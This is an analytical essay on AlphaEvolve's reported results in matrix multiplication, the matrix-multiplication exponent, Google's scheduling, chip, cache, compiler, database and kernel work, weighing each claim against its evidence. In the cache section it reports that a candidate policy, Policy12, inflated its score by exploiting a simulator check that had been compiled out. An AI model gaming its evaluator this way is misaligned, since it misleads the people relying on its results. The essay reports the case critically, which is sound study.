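One can apply the scheme to the two bracketed matrices and then undo the change. U, V and W contain only fixed numbers, so they can be absorbed into the scheme's weights without changing the number of multiplications. Each choice of the three matrices gives an equivalent scheme with different weights. The paper first shows how a change of coordinates containing i can introduce complex numbers into a real scheme, turning the factor a11 + a22 in Strassen's scheme into a11 − i·a22. The goal was to find a choice that would remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme. Because two triples generate all 48 by symmetry, it was enough to check those two and four generators of the symmetry group.

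The same approach gave a rational version of the 63-multiplication scheme for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices. According to the white paper's caption, which Davis quotes, only three of AlphaEvolve's record schemes use complex multiplications. The third is for 4×4 by 4×8 matrices, and two copies of the rational 4×4 scheme handle it. Davis's objection therefore no longer applies to any of the records, though people rather than AlphaEvolve resolved it.

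Such a conversion isn't always possible. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* gives a general procedure that either produces rational versions of a scheme or proves that none exists. It shows that no rational scheme is equivalent to Smirnov's 104-multiplication scheme for 4×4 by 4×9, which contains the square root of 161. AlphaEvolve's rounding therefore did prevent it from finding that scheme, though a different rational scheme with 104 multiplications could still exist.

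### Search without a language model

AlphaEvolve's strongest competitor on small matrices is a method called flip graph search, in which a computer takes a correct scheme and changes it at random in steps that keep it correct. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) defines the basic step, the flip. It applies to two triples that share an ingredient, for example the same sum L of entries from the first matrix:

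L·R·P + L·R′·P′ = L·R·(P + P′) + L·(R′ − R)·P′.

The two sides are equal because the two L·R·P′ terms cancel when the right side is expanded. The number of multiplications stays the same unless R′ equals R, in which case the last term is zero and one multiplication disappears. The search makes huge numbers of random flips until this happens.

A scheme can also reach a dead end, where no sequence of flips leads to a lower rank. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) describes the usual remedy: keep a pool of different schemes at each rank and start each random walk from one of them. Another move, called a plus transition, raises the rank by one so the search can get past a dead end. The pool serves the same purpose as AlphaEvolve's varied population of programs, but flip graph search changes the schemes themselves. Every scheme along the way is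 exact, so the method needs no rounding at the end.

Many of these searches run modulo 2, which is simple and fast. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) mentions Hensel lifting, a standard technique that can sometimes turn the result into a scheme with whole numbers. Working modulo 2 may help explain why flip graph search missed the new 4×4 scheme. The rational version needs division by 2, which is impossible modulo 2, so such a search could not find it.

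For other sizes, the conventional method did as well as AlphaEvolve or better. In February 2025, Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole used flip graphs with built-in symmetry to find schemes with 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. Three months later, AlphaEvolve matched the 5×5 result but needed three more multiplications for 6×6. No method stands out for 3×3 matrices. Kauers and Wood (2025) note that earlier searches with logical constraint solvers found many new schemes with 23 multiplications but none with fewer.

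The 4×4 result has held up best. The University of Lille's online catalogue still lists 48 as the best known rank, and its more recent entries for this size reduce the number of additions or improve the accuracy. Across all the sizes, the results show that AlphaEvolve is a strong method, one of several that keep beating each other's records. Novikov and colleagues counted 14 improvements over the literature as of one date, and in at least one of those cases another project made the same improvement at the same time.

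### Whether fewer multiplications save time

A 4,096×4,096 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid six times before reaching single numbers. At each split, the new scheme uses 48 multiplications and Strassen's uses 49, so the new scheme needs 11.6% fewer multiplications in all ((48/49)^6 ≈ 0.884). That figure counts multiplications of single numbers, for which an addition takes about as much computation as a multiplication.

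Researchers write the total number of additions and multiplications for large n×n matrices as c·n^e, where e is the exponent and c is the leading constant. Strassen's original scheme uses 18 additions per recursive step and has c = 7. A variant by Winograd uses 15 and has c = 6. In 2017 Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz lowered the constant to 5 by converting both matrices to different coordinates before the recursion and converting the result back afterward. Each recursive step needs fewer additions in the new coordinates.

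The rational 48-multiplication scheme started with a higher constant, 10.84 in the program that Dumas and colleagues print. The University of Lille catalogue now lists a 2026 program with a constant of 7 3/8, which implies 204 additions and scalings per step, down from 315. Dumas and colleagues reach a constant of 7 by changing coordinates.

The best constants are then 7 for the new scheme, with an exponent of about 2.7925, and 5 for the older one, with an exponent of about 2.8074. The new scheme needs fewer operations once n^0.0149 exceeds 7/5, at n of about 6.7 billion. One matrix of that size would take up about 360 million terabytes. This estimate still favors the new scheme, because the formula leaves out the operations needed to change coordinates. For the new scheme, their number grows with an exponent of about 2.777, almost as fast as the main operation count.

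But this comparison is also unfair to the new scheme, because it assumes that both methods keep splitting the matrices down to single numbers. A sensible program stops at blocks of moderate size and multiplies those by the textbook method. The table gives the total number of additions and multiplications, weighted equally, for 4,096×4,096 matrices with three rounds of splitting, which leave 64×64 blocks. The total for the new scheme is based on the 204-addition program.

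| Method | Operations, in billions |
|---|---|
| Textbook | 137.4 |
| Winograd's variant of Strassen, two steps per round | 63.5 |
| Rational 48-multiplication scheme | 60.3 |

On this count, the new scheme saves 5%. With the shorter program, it uses less arithmetic than Winograd's variant once the blocks are larger than about 20×20.

Doing 5% less arithmetic may not save 5% of the running time. Numerical libraries mostly use the textbook method, even though Strassen's would halve the operation count in this example, because orderly memory access matters more for speed on real chips. The new scheme makes memory access a bigger problem because it has to hold many temporary sums of blocks. Dumas and colleagues describe the rational version as a first step towards showing that such schemes are practical. They leave for future work how to order the operations to save memory and use a processor's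 cache well. The scheme ran slower than Strassen's in the earlier test by PhialsBasement, but that implementation was unpolished, so the test doesn't settle the question. The evidence so far supports the claim that the scheme uses fewer multiplications and, with good programming, slightly fewer operations overall, but not that it runs faster.

### Rounding error

Fast schemes also tend to lose accuracy, because they add and subtract large quantities that later cancel, while the rounding errors stay in the result. A standard way to bound the error uses a growth factor, the factor by which one round of the scheme can multiply the error bound. The coordinate changes that removed the complex numbers also change this factor. In *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) use such changes to search among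 equivalent schemes for those with a small growth factor.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) did the same for the 48-multiplication scheme in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*. A July 2026 revision lowered the exponent in the new variant's error bound from about 2.39 to 2.335. The ranking depends on whether one measures the size of the input matrices by their largest entry or by the square root of the sum of their squared entries. The figures below are growth factors for one 4×4 round, with the output error measured by its largest entry. The 2×2 schemes need two steps for each such round, so their factors are the squares of the published ones.

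| Scheme | Inputs measured by largest entry | Inputs measured by root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, two steps | 144 | 46.6 |
| Accurate 2×2 variant of 2024, two steps | 306 | 35.6 |
| First rational 48 | 288 | 38.2 |
| More accurate 48 | 148 | 25.5 |

Strassen's scheme narrowly keeps the best bound by the first measure, but the new variant is clearly better by the second. Dumas and colleagues argue that the second measure is a better guide to what happens in practice, and they report that the new variant is more accurate than earlier fast schemes on random matrices. The improvement requires extra additions. The catalogue lists a leading constant of 9 3/16 for the accurate variant, against 7 3/8 for the one with the fewest operations, and so far no scheme has both the smallest error and the smallest operation count.

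### The exponent for very large matrices

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to a different record, the best proven upper bound on ω, the exponent for multiplying very large matrices. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The methods behind this record are unrelated to small schemes like the 48-multiplication one, and Davis rightly calls them completely impractical.

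Their team includes Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had worked on earlier records. The modern bounds come from an optimisation problem in which any values that satisfy the constraints prove an upper bound on ω. As long as someone checks the constraints exactly, a search may produce a weaker bound than necessary but not a false one.

People did the first part of the work. The problem has a setting called the recursion level, and higher levels allow better bounds but need far more parameters. The previous record used level 3, with about 25,000 parameters. To reach level 4, with nearly 7 million, Dupont and colleagues rewrote the problem so that graphics processors could handle its parts in parallel. They also expressed its probabilities in a form that always satisfies the basic constraints, so gradient descent could adjust them freely. These changes alone lowered the bound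 by about 0.000097.

AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimisation program. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, and its score was the bound it reached. This brought the total improvement to about 0.000162, with AlphaEvolve's stage accounting for roughly 40% of it. It is unclear how much of that came from better code, because each new program started from the best solution its parent had found and so also benefited from all the earlier computing. Dupont and colleagues don't report how far the human-written optimiser would have got with the same total running time.

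| Result | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|
| Previous record, 2025 | 2.371339 |
| Human reformulation and gradient descent | about 2.371242 |
| The same with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 |
| Public certificate known as BSD, 2026 | 2.371169353 |
| Zadeh, October 2026 | 2.37115924 |

The record lasted about two months at most. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) starts from Dupont and colleagues' formulation and reduces the number of parameters to 212,820 by having many parts of the problem share them. It then uses a quasi-Newton method, an established technique that estimates curvature as well as slope, and scales the steps so that parameters with little weight aren't neglected. The paper comes with the full solution and a checking program that needs only standard Python. Dupont and colleagues also checked their bound in exact arithmetic, and in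 August they were still preparing to release their code and solution.

Dupont and colleagues describe their gain as comparable to most improvements of the past 40 years. That is a little generous, since five of the seven steps Zadeh lists between 1990 and 2025 were larger. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent by 0.000162 reduces n^ω by about 0.2%. If OpenAI's unreviewed claim of methods that approach an exponent of 2.25 holds up, it would make all of these bounds obsolete. Dupont and colleagues expect only modest further gains from better optimisation and think a larger improvement probably needs new mathematics.

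## Scheduling and chip design: measurements reported by Google

Google reports that its scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Outsiders can't check that figure, though they can check a matrix multiplication scheme exactly. But the rule itself is public and short enough to work through by hand.

### Stranded processors and a one-line rule

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to decide which machine runs which job. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a workload that ranges from services such as Gmail, which should never go down, to batch jobs that take seconds to days. Borg manages machines in groups called cells, and the median cell had about 10,000 machines at the time. Each job requests a certain amount of processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while 12 of its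 processors are idle, it can't accept any more jobs, and those processors are stranded. This is the bin packing problem that FunSearch was applied to, except that each item has two sizes.

Borg places a job in two steps. It first finds the machines that meet the job's requirements and have enough free resources. It then scores those machines and picks the best. AlphaEvolve's rule supplies one part of the score:

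score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, and three machines could run it.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| 16 processors, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 12 processors, 4 GB |
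| 40 processors, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 processors, 144 GB |

The job goes to the third machine, which has the highest score. The second machine scores lowest because of the terms m/c and c/m, whose sum is 2 when c equals m and grows as the two shares move apart. The job needs 4 GB per processor, but the second machine has only 1.25 GB free for each. Placing the job there would leave 12 processors free with only 4 GB of memory, probably stranding most of them. The other two machines have exactly 4 GB free per processor and would keep that ratio after taking the job.

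When two machines both have the right proportions, their ranking depends only on c + m, and the one with more room scores higher. A machine that the job would fill exactly scores −4, the lowest possible score when the proportions match, even though an exact fit strands nothing. Novikov and colleagues don't explain why favouring the emptier machine helps. One plausible reason is that a large remainder can fit jobs with a wider range of CPU and memory needs than a small one can.

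The formula can also give a good placement a poor score. Suppose a job needing 12 processors and 4 GB arrives while the second machine still has room for it. Placing it there would leave 4 processors and 16 GB, a perfect fit for the job in the table. Yet the rule scores this placement at −4.97, because it favours keeping the ratio of free processors to free memory the same, even when changing it would help. How much this matters depends on which jobs tend to arrive. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so its success there doesn't guarantee that it would suit another company's data centres.

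### From simulator to fleet

An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using. A simulator of Google's data centres evaluated candidate rules by replaying historical snapshots of jobs and machines. Google's team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. It beat the production rule there too, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources on average. In the launch post of May 2025, they add that the rule had been in production for over a year.

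It was sensible to test the rule on held-out workloads before rolling it out across the fleet, which is a harder test. The held-out workloads were recent, so they also tested whether the rule still works when workloads change. The gain is 0.7%, equivalent to adding 70 machines to a cell of 10,000.

The human baseline was the heuristic then in production, and its earlier history is partly public. Borg originally spread jobs across all machines, which left headroom for sudden load but broke up the free space that large jobs need. Best fit packs jobs tightly, which hurts jobs whose resource needs were underestimated. By 2015 Google had moved to a hybrid designed to reduce stranded resources, and Verma and colleagues report that it packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. Google's engineers had been working on stranding for years before AlphaEvolve.

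Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the rule that AlphaEvolve replaced was still the 2015 hybrid, or how much engineers had worked on it since, so the published evidence doesn't show how hard the 0.7% was to find. An extra 0.7% would be impressive if engineers had retuned the rule every year. But if they had left it alone while the workload changed, an engineer with the same simulator might have recovered much of the 0.7% in a few weeks.

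### What company telemetry can establish

The 0.7% comes from telemetry, the measurements that a company's systems collect about their own operation. Its advantage over a laboratory benchmark is that it covers the actual jobs and machines. But outside readers see only the final number, which leaves several questions unanswered.

It isn't clear what the percentage measures. "Compute resources" could mean processors, memory or some weighted mixture, and a rule that frees a lot of memory may free few processors.

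The method of comparison matters even more, and Novikov and colleagues don't say which one they used. Once the new rule runs everywhere, no machines are left running the old one, and comparing the fleet before and after the rollout would mix the rule's effect with every other change in jobs and hardware. A cleaner test would run the old rule in some randomly chosen cells and the new one in the rest over the same weeks. Google could also replay recent jobs under the old rule in the simulator that Verma and colleagues describe, which contains a complete copy of the code of Borg's central controller. The 0.7% would then be partly a simulated result.

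The 0.7% figure also has no error range. If the share of stranded resources drifts by half a percentage point from month to month, a single before-and-after comparison could show most of that 0.7% by chance. An average over a year and many cells would be much more reliable.

No outside body has published an audit of these measurements, and Google decides which results to announce. Google has had a commercial interest in the results since it began selling access to AlphaEvolve. Readers don't learn how many production heuristics the system failed to improve, so they can't judge how often it beats Google's engineers.

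A rule that stranded more resources would cost Google money every day, so the people who deployed this one had good reason to check that it helped. It is therefore reasonable to believe that it beats its predecessor, but Google is the only source for the size of the gain, 0.7%. The same applies to the 23% speedup of the Gemini training kernel. Outsiders can run the published formula on public workload records, including a month of Borg data from 2011, but they can't compare it with the production rule, which Google hasn't released with it.

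### Why Google could risk deploying the rule

The machine-written code had very little control over Google's data centres. Borg rules out unsuitable machines before scoring begins, so even a terrible formula could not send a job to a machine that lacked the memory the job had requested. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The formula is also only one of several scoring criteria, which include interrupting as few running jobs as possible and spreading a job across separate power supplies.

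A bad formula could still waste resources or slow jobs down. Verma and colleagues note that tight packing especially hurts batch jobs that request very little processor capacity and use idle capacity when it is available. In 2015, 20% of lower-priority tasks requested less than a tenth of a processor. Recovering resources for some jobs might therefore take idle capacity from others. Novikov and colleagues report no figures on job speed or interruptions, so the 0.7% may be a gross gain that leaves out some losses.

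Google's team also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and reward. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's code performed better, but give no figures. The team also chose the code because engineers can read it, predict its behavior, find faults in it and deploy it easily. These advantages are credible. A reader can find the blind spot described above with a calculator, whereas finding a similar weakness in a neural network usually requires running it on many cases, which may still miss the problem.

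### A chip improvement that other tools also found

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is Google's AI chip. Engineers describe its circuits in a hardware language called Verilog, and software called synthesis tools then simplifies the description and turns it into logic gates. Google's team used AlphaEvolve to try to reduce the chip area and power used by an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, without changing what the circuit does. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of its Verilog that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct.

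Ordinary addition can illustrate an unnecessary bit, though Novikov and colleagues don't print the circuit. Two 8-bit numbers add up to at most 255 + 255 = 510, which fits in 9 bits. If a designer reserves 10 bits for the sum, the tenth is always zero and its wiring serves no purpose.

The white paper also reports that synthesis tools later in the design process had independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve's Verilog is leaner than the engineers' version, but the synthesis tools would presumably have removed the extra bits anyway, in which case the finished chip gained little or nothing. The remaining benefit is that engineers get the simplification earlier, in code they can read. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for area or power. Their launch post says that the rewrite went into an upcoming TPU but doesn't mention the synthesis tools.

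Google DeepMind's update of May 2026 describes the chip work in grander terms than a year earlier. In it, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of the next TPUs. That doesn't sound like the earlier change, which simply removed unnecessary bits, so Dean may mean a later circuit. The update also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It doesn't give the area or power of either circuit after synthesis, though the earlier case shows that this comparison is necessary.

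### The cache claim of May 2026

The same update lists further gains in Google's infrastructure, each in a sentence or two. One involves caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of data close to the processor. When a cache is full, a replacement policy determines which block of data to discard. According to the update, AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, a task that had "previously required a concerted, human-intensive effort spanning months".

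The update cites no paper, but its wording closely matches *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), and the update's credits include both Gupta and Jain. ArchAgent uses AlphaEvolve to write cache policies for ChampSim, a widely used simulator that replays recorded programs on a model processor. It scores each policy by the number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. The search started from the code of Mockingjay, which was published in 2022 and was the best policy known on SPEC 2006, a standard set of benchmark programs.

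The two-day result comes from 11 public recordings of Google workloads. The table shows speed relative to the simple policy of discarding the least recently used block. Prefetching means loading data before the program requests it.

| Policy | Without prefetching | With prefetching |
|---|---|---|
| SHiP, designed by people | +3.0% | +2.9% |
| Policy61, four days of search | +4.7% | +5.4% |
| Policy62, two days of search | +6.1% | +8.2% |

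Gupta and colleagues report a gain of 5.3% over the best earlier policy, which is the difference between 8.2% and 2.9%. That figure is for runs with prefetching, the more favourable setting. Without prefetching, the lead is 3.1 percentage points. The baseline was also weak in one respect, because AlphaEvolve wasn't competing with a policy that people had spent months tuning for these data-centre workloads, which Gupta and colleagues describe as previously unexplored. With prefetching, Mockingjay ran 9.5% slower than the simple policy, because what works on SPEC programs can fail badly on data-centre software.

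The comparison of two days with several months is hypothetical. *ArchAgent* says that designing such a policy by hand "would require" months of effort. The update changed this to "previously required", which implies that people had done the same job and taken that long.

On SPEC 2006, which researchers have studied for years, the search took 18 days and beat Mockingjay by 0.7% without prefetching and 0.9% with it. Gupta and colleagues say the search was three to five times faster than human development, based on estimates from the creators of the earlier policies. Those estimates fairly leave out time spent writing papers. But AlphaEvolve started with Mockingjay's finished code, and the 18 days don't include the human effort of setting up the search and checking the results.

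That checking was essential. An earlier candidate, Policy12, seemed to beat Mockingjay on SPEC by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it, several times the genuine gain. It did so by skipping the cache when writing data. ChampSim doesn't support this, but compiling the simulator for speed had removed the check that should have caught it. The simulator therefore lost the skipped data and didn't count the time needed to write it to memory. Gupta and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this clear case of evaluator exploitation. They also had to check by hand whether policies were realistic to build, because the language models sometimes produced policies whose records exceeded the 48 KB limit.

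The final tests ran the same programs for longer, so they show that the gains hold in longer runs, but not that they extend to new programs. The tests also ran entirely in simulation, and a follow-up paper, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), restates the gains as ChampSim results. Simulators like ChampSim don't measure how much chip area a policy needs or whether it would force a lower clock speed, so the speedup on a real chip could be smaller. But this evidence is easier to assess than the 0.7% figure, because the simulator and the recordings are public and the comparison policies are named.

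### Compiled programs that are nearly 9% smaller

The update also credits AlphaEvolve with insights for compiler strategies that cut the storage needed for software by nearly 9%. A compiler turns source code into a program a machine can run. The claim probably comes from *Magellan*, in which Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) report a figure of 8.79% for LLVM, a compiler Google uses widely.

The task was function inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining usually makes a program longer, but it can make it shorter if the original function is no longer needed or the compiler can simplify the copy. AlphaEvolve started with a rule that never inlines anything, and the evaluator measured the size of an internal Google search application compiled with each new rule. As with Borg, the evolved rule chooses only among safe options, because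 the compiler first checks whether inlining is legal.

Chen and colleagues then tried the best rule on more than ten production programs, a useful test on new cases. The programs came out 8.79% smaller on average than with LLVM's standard handwritten rule. But a neural network that Google already had, trained about two years earlier, achieved an 8.52% reduction on the same programs. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) call the two results "on par" in October slides also titled *Magellan*. They also say that Google already used machine-learned inlining in Chrome on mobile devices, the Android search app and its Fuchsia operating system.

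For software that already uses the network, switching to the evolved rule would therefore make programs only about 0.3% smaller. The "nearly 9%" is correct relative to the handwritten rule, but Google had already obtained most of that saving with the network. The evolved rule does have the practical advantage of being 143 lines of readable code that doesn't require a neural network inside the compiler. LLVM's handwritten version has 2,115 lines, but it also balances program size against speed, and Chen and colleagues warn that an evolved rule that did the same might not stay so short.

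The results were less striking when the goal was to make programs faster. Starting from scratch, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off at 2.4% slower than LLVM's handwritten rule, and a search with the newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't beat that rule either. Gemini 3 Pro got ahead, by 0.61%, only when it continued from the best rule of the earlier search. On register allocation, which decides what data the processor keeps in its fastest storage, AlphaEvolve's rule ended 0.15% behind the human one. The update mentions none of these results, so on its own it gives a much more favorable impression of how AlphaEvolve compares with compiler engineers.

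### Spanner's 20%

The least documented claim concerns Spanner, Google's distributed database. Databases of this type first write new data to small sorted files and later merge these into larger ones, a process called compaction. Each merge rewrites old data, so saving one gigabyte can cause several gigabytes of writing. The ratio of data written to data saved is called write amplification. According to the update, AlphaEvolve refined Spanner's compaction rules and reduced write amplification by 20%.

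The update doesn't give the actual starting figure or say how well engineers had tuned the old rules. It also doesn't mention side effects, although compaction usually involves a trade-off. A database that merges its files less often writes less, but it may keep more outdated data and have to search more files to answer a request. In the July 2026 product launch, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius repeat the 20% alongside the compiler and TPU claims but add no measurements. It is still unclear whether the figure comes from a simulator, a test system or live databases, and how the reduction affected storage space and read speed.

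## Training kernels: speedups reported by Google

Google has documented its 23% speedup of a Gemini training kernel better than it documented the Spanner figure. It timed the kernel on real chips and kept half of the test cases out of the search. Because the kernel is only one part of training, the speedup shortened Gemini's training by about 1%.

### Why block size matters

An accelerator chip has a large, slow main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its arithmetic units. Tiling splits a large matrix product into blocks that fit in the fast memory. Suppose a chip multiplies two 4×4 matrices, A and B, and computes one entry of the result at a time. Each entry needs a row of four numbers from A and a column of four from B, so the 16 entries take 16 × 8 = 128 loads from slow memory. If the chip instead computes the result in 2×2 blocks, each block needs two rows and two columns,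 or 16 numbers, so the four blocks take 64 loads. The chip does 64 multiplications either way, but with blocks it uses each loaded number twice instead of once.

A block size consists of three numbers, M, N and P. The chip multiplies an M×N block of A by an N×P block of B and adds the product to an M×P block of the result. If A is an a×b matrix and B is b×c, then

loads = a·b·c · (1/M + 1/P)

space in fast memory = M·N + N·P + M·P

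Larger blocks therefore save loads but take up more fast memory.

Block size strongly affects how fast the TPUv5e, one of Google's chips, can run. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* lists a peak of 197 trillion operations a second for the chip's matrix units. Its main memory delivers 820 GB a second, or 410 billion two-byte numbers. To keep the matrix units busy, the chip has to do about 480 operations for every number it loads. With square blocks, the number of operations per number loaded equals the length of the block's side. Blocks of 128×128 therefore limit the chip to about 27% of its peak speed, and it needs blocks of roughly 480×480 to reach the peak.

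The largest block that fits isn't always the best, because the shape of the input also matters. If the result has 600 rows and the kernel pads the last block with zeros, two blocks of 512 rows cover 1,024 rows and waste 41% of the work. Two blocks of 304 rows cover 608 and waste about 1%. The space available for blocks also varies, because other operations running around the product need fast memory.

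XLA, Google's machine-learning compiler, further complicates the choice of block shapes because some of the hundreds of steps it applies to a program depend on those shapes. A small change in shape can trigger or prevent an optimisation, and engineers often find out only by running the code.

### Tuning every shape or writing one rule

Novikov and colleagues describe two common ways to choose block sizes. One is autotuning, in which software times many block sizes on the chip for one input shape and keeps the fastest. Autotuning has to start again whenever the shape changes, which interrupts researchers trying out different models.

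The other way is to use a heuristic that takes any shape and immediately returns a block size. A crude heuristic might always choose 512, or the whole side if that is shorter. For the 600-row result above, it would choose 512, the wasteful option. Writing a good heuristic requires detailed knowledge of the kernel, the chip and the compiler, and Novikov and colleagues call this work a major engineering bottleneck.

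Google used AlphaEvolve to improve such a heuristic for one matrix multiplication kernel. It automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users, gave half of the shapes to the search, and kept the other half to test whether the winning heuristic worked on new cases. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with the block sizes that each candidate heuristic set. With the new heuristic, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one Google's experts had designed, and Google put the new heuristic into production.

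The search chose block sizes and did not change the mathematics, so a bad candidate could make the kernel slow but could not make it compute the wrong product. This rules out a common failure in kernel measurement, in which a kernel looks fast because it skips part of the work. Block size can still affect the rounding of the last digits, because it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers.

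The held-out shapes make the result more credible, but they came from the same users as the others, so they resemble the shapes the heuristic was evolved for. Results could differ for a new model or chip. Novikov and colleagues don't give the number of shapes, the type of TPU or the results for individual shapes, and it is unclear whether the average gives more weight to the shapes that training uses most. Their paper includes the scheduling rule but not this heuristic.

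Google reports no comparison with autotuning either. That comparison would have been useful because autotuning shows roughly how fast the kernel can run on a given shape. If autotuned block sizes would make the kernel 25% faster than the experts' heuristic does, AlphaEvolve found nearly all of the available gain. If they would make it 60% faster, AlphaEvolve missed most of the gain, and the experts' heuristic was a weak baseline. Google already had the shapes and the timing code, so it could have run this comparison on at least a sample of the shapes.

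### How 23% becomes 1%

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, which is a saving of 18.7%. If that saving shortened the whole of training by 1%, the kernel's original share of training time, p, follows from

p × 0.187 = 0.01, so p ≈ 0.053.

The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time. If "23% speedup" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share was about 4%. Both are rough estimates, since the reported 1% could have been rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%. Novikov and colleagues call the 1% "corresponding", so they may have calculated it from the kernel's share of training time rather than measured it by comparing two training runs.

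Training a large language model consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Since this kernel's share is only 5%, other kernels or compiler-generated code presumably handle most of the multiplications.

The same arithmetic limits every improvement to a single component. If a component takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new total time = (1 − p) + p/s,

with the old total counted as 1. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even if the component took no time at all, the total could fall only by p. The table shows how much of the total time a faster component saves.

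| Component's share of total time | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 50% |

Work on this kernel alone could not have saved much more than 5% of Gemini's training time. Each further speedup of the same size also saves less, because the kernel's share of training time shrinks. After the first speedup, the kernel takes about 4.4% of training time, and another 23% speedup would save 0.8%. Larger savings have to come from many components or from changes to the training process as a whole. A 1% saving is still worth a lot of money to a company that trains models at Google's scale, but that doesn't establish how much it matters for the pace of AI progress.

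### Months of engineering and days of search

In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" to days of automated experiments. In the launch post, dated two days earlier, they put the engineers' time at "weeks of expert effort". They publish no record of the hours in either place, so it is hard to know which figure is right.

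The comparison also sets the months or weeks that people worked against the days that an automated search ran. Those days apparently leave out the time people spent choosing the kernel, collecting the shapes, writing the evaluator and putting the result into production. The figure in days also doesn't show how much hardware the search used. In the encryption project described below, the search ran on 100 chips for 24 hours, or 2,400 chip-hours. Novikov and colleagues give no such total for the Gemini kernel.

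It is also unclear whether AlphaEvolve started from the experts' block-size heuristic, as it started from the rule already in production when it evolved the scheduling rule. If it did, some of the months of engineering should count toward the time its result took as well.

The preparation can be the hard part. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) quotes a practitioner who had studied several such systems and credits almost all of their results to "very well designed environments" for the language model and the search.

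Google's claim has some merit, though, because most of the preparation is reusable. When a new chip arrives, engineers can run the same timing code on it and start another search, while a person writing a heuristic by hand would have to relearn much of the hardware. A reduction from months to days is therefore more plausible for the second or third heuristic than for the first. Google's published evidence supports the claim that the search saves engineers time, but doesn't establish how much.

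### FlashAttention and the compiler's code

Google's 32% speedup of FlashAttention is a separate result with a different kind of baseline. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others. A simple program builds a table with an entry for every pair of pieces, which becomes huge for long texts. FlashAttention, a method designed by people, works through this table in blocks and never stores all of it in slow memory.

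Google's engineers write FlashAttention in Pallas, an extension of the JAX programming library for custom kernels. XLA then translates it into a series of intermediate versions, each closer to what the hardware runs. AlphaEvolve edited these intermediate versions directly, although Novikov and colleagues explain that their format is meant for debugging, not for developers to edit. The test case was one configuration of a heavily used model running on graphics processors (GPUs). The model was answering requests (inference), so this speedup doesn't shorten training.

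The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The combined speedup must be between those figures. In the launch post, Novikov and colleagues give the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5%, which suggests it was the best of several measurements.

The baseline was the compiler's output. People had designed the method, the kernel and the compiler, but according to the launch post, engineers don't normally tune code at this level by hand, so AlphaEvolve wasn't competing with a specialist's hand-tuned code. The natural human comparison would be the fastest FlashAttention code that specialists have written for the same GPU, but Novikov and colleagues don't report one. Their result does show that the compiler's output could be made considerably faster in this configuration. It is unknown whether the same edits help with other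 models or input sizes, because this experiment had no equivalent of the held-out shapes.

Correctness needed more care here than with block sizes, because editing this code can change what the program computes. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs. This test can miss errors that appear only on rare inputs, so human experts examined the final version and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't describe how the experts confirmed this or mention using the faster code in production.

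### Encryption kernels with public code

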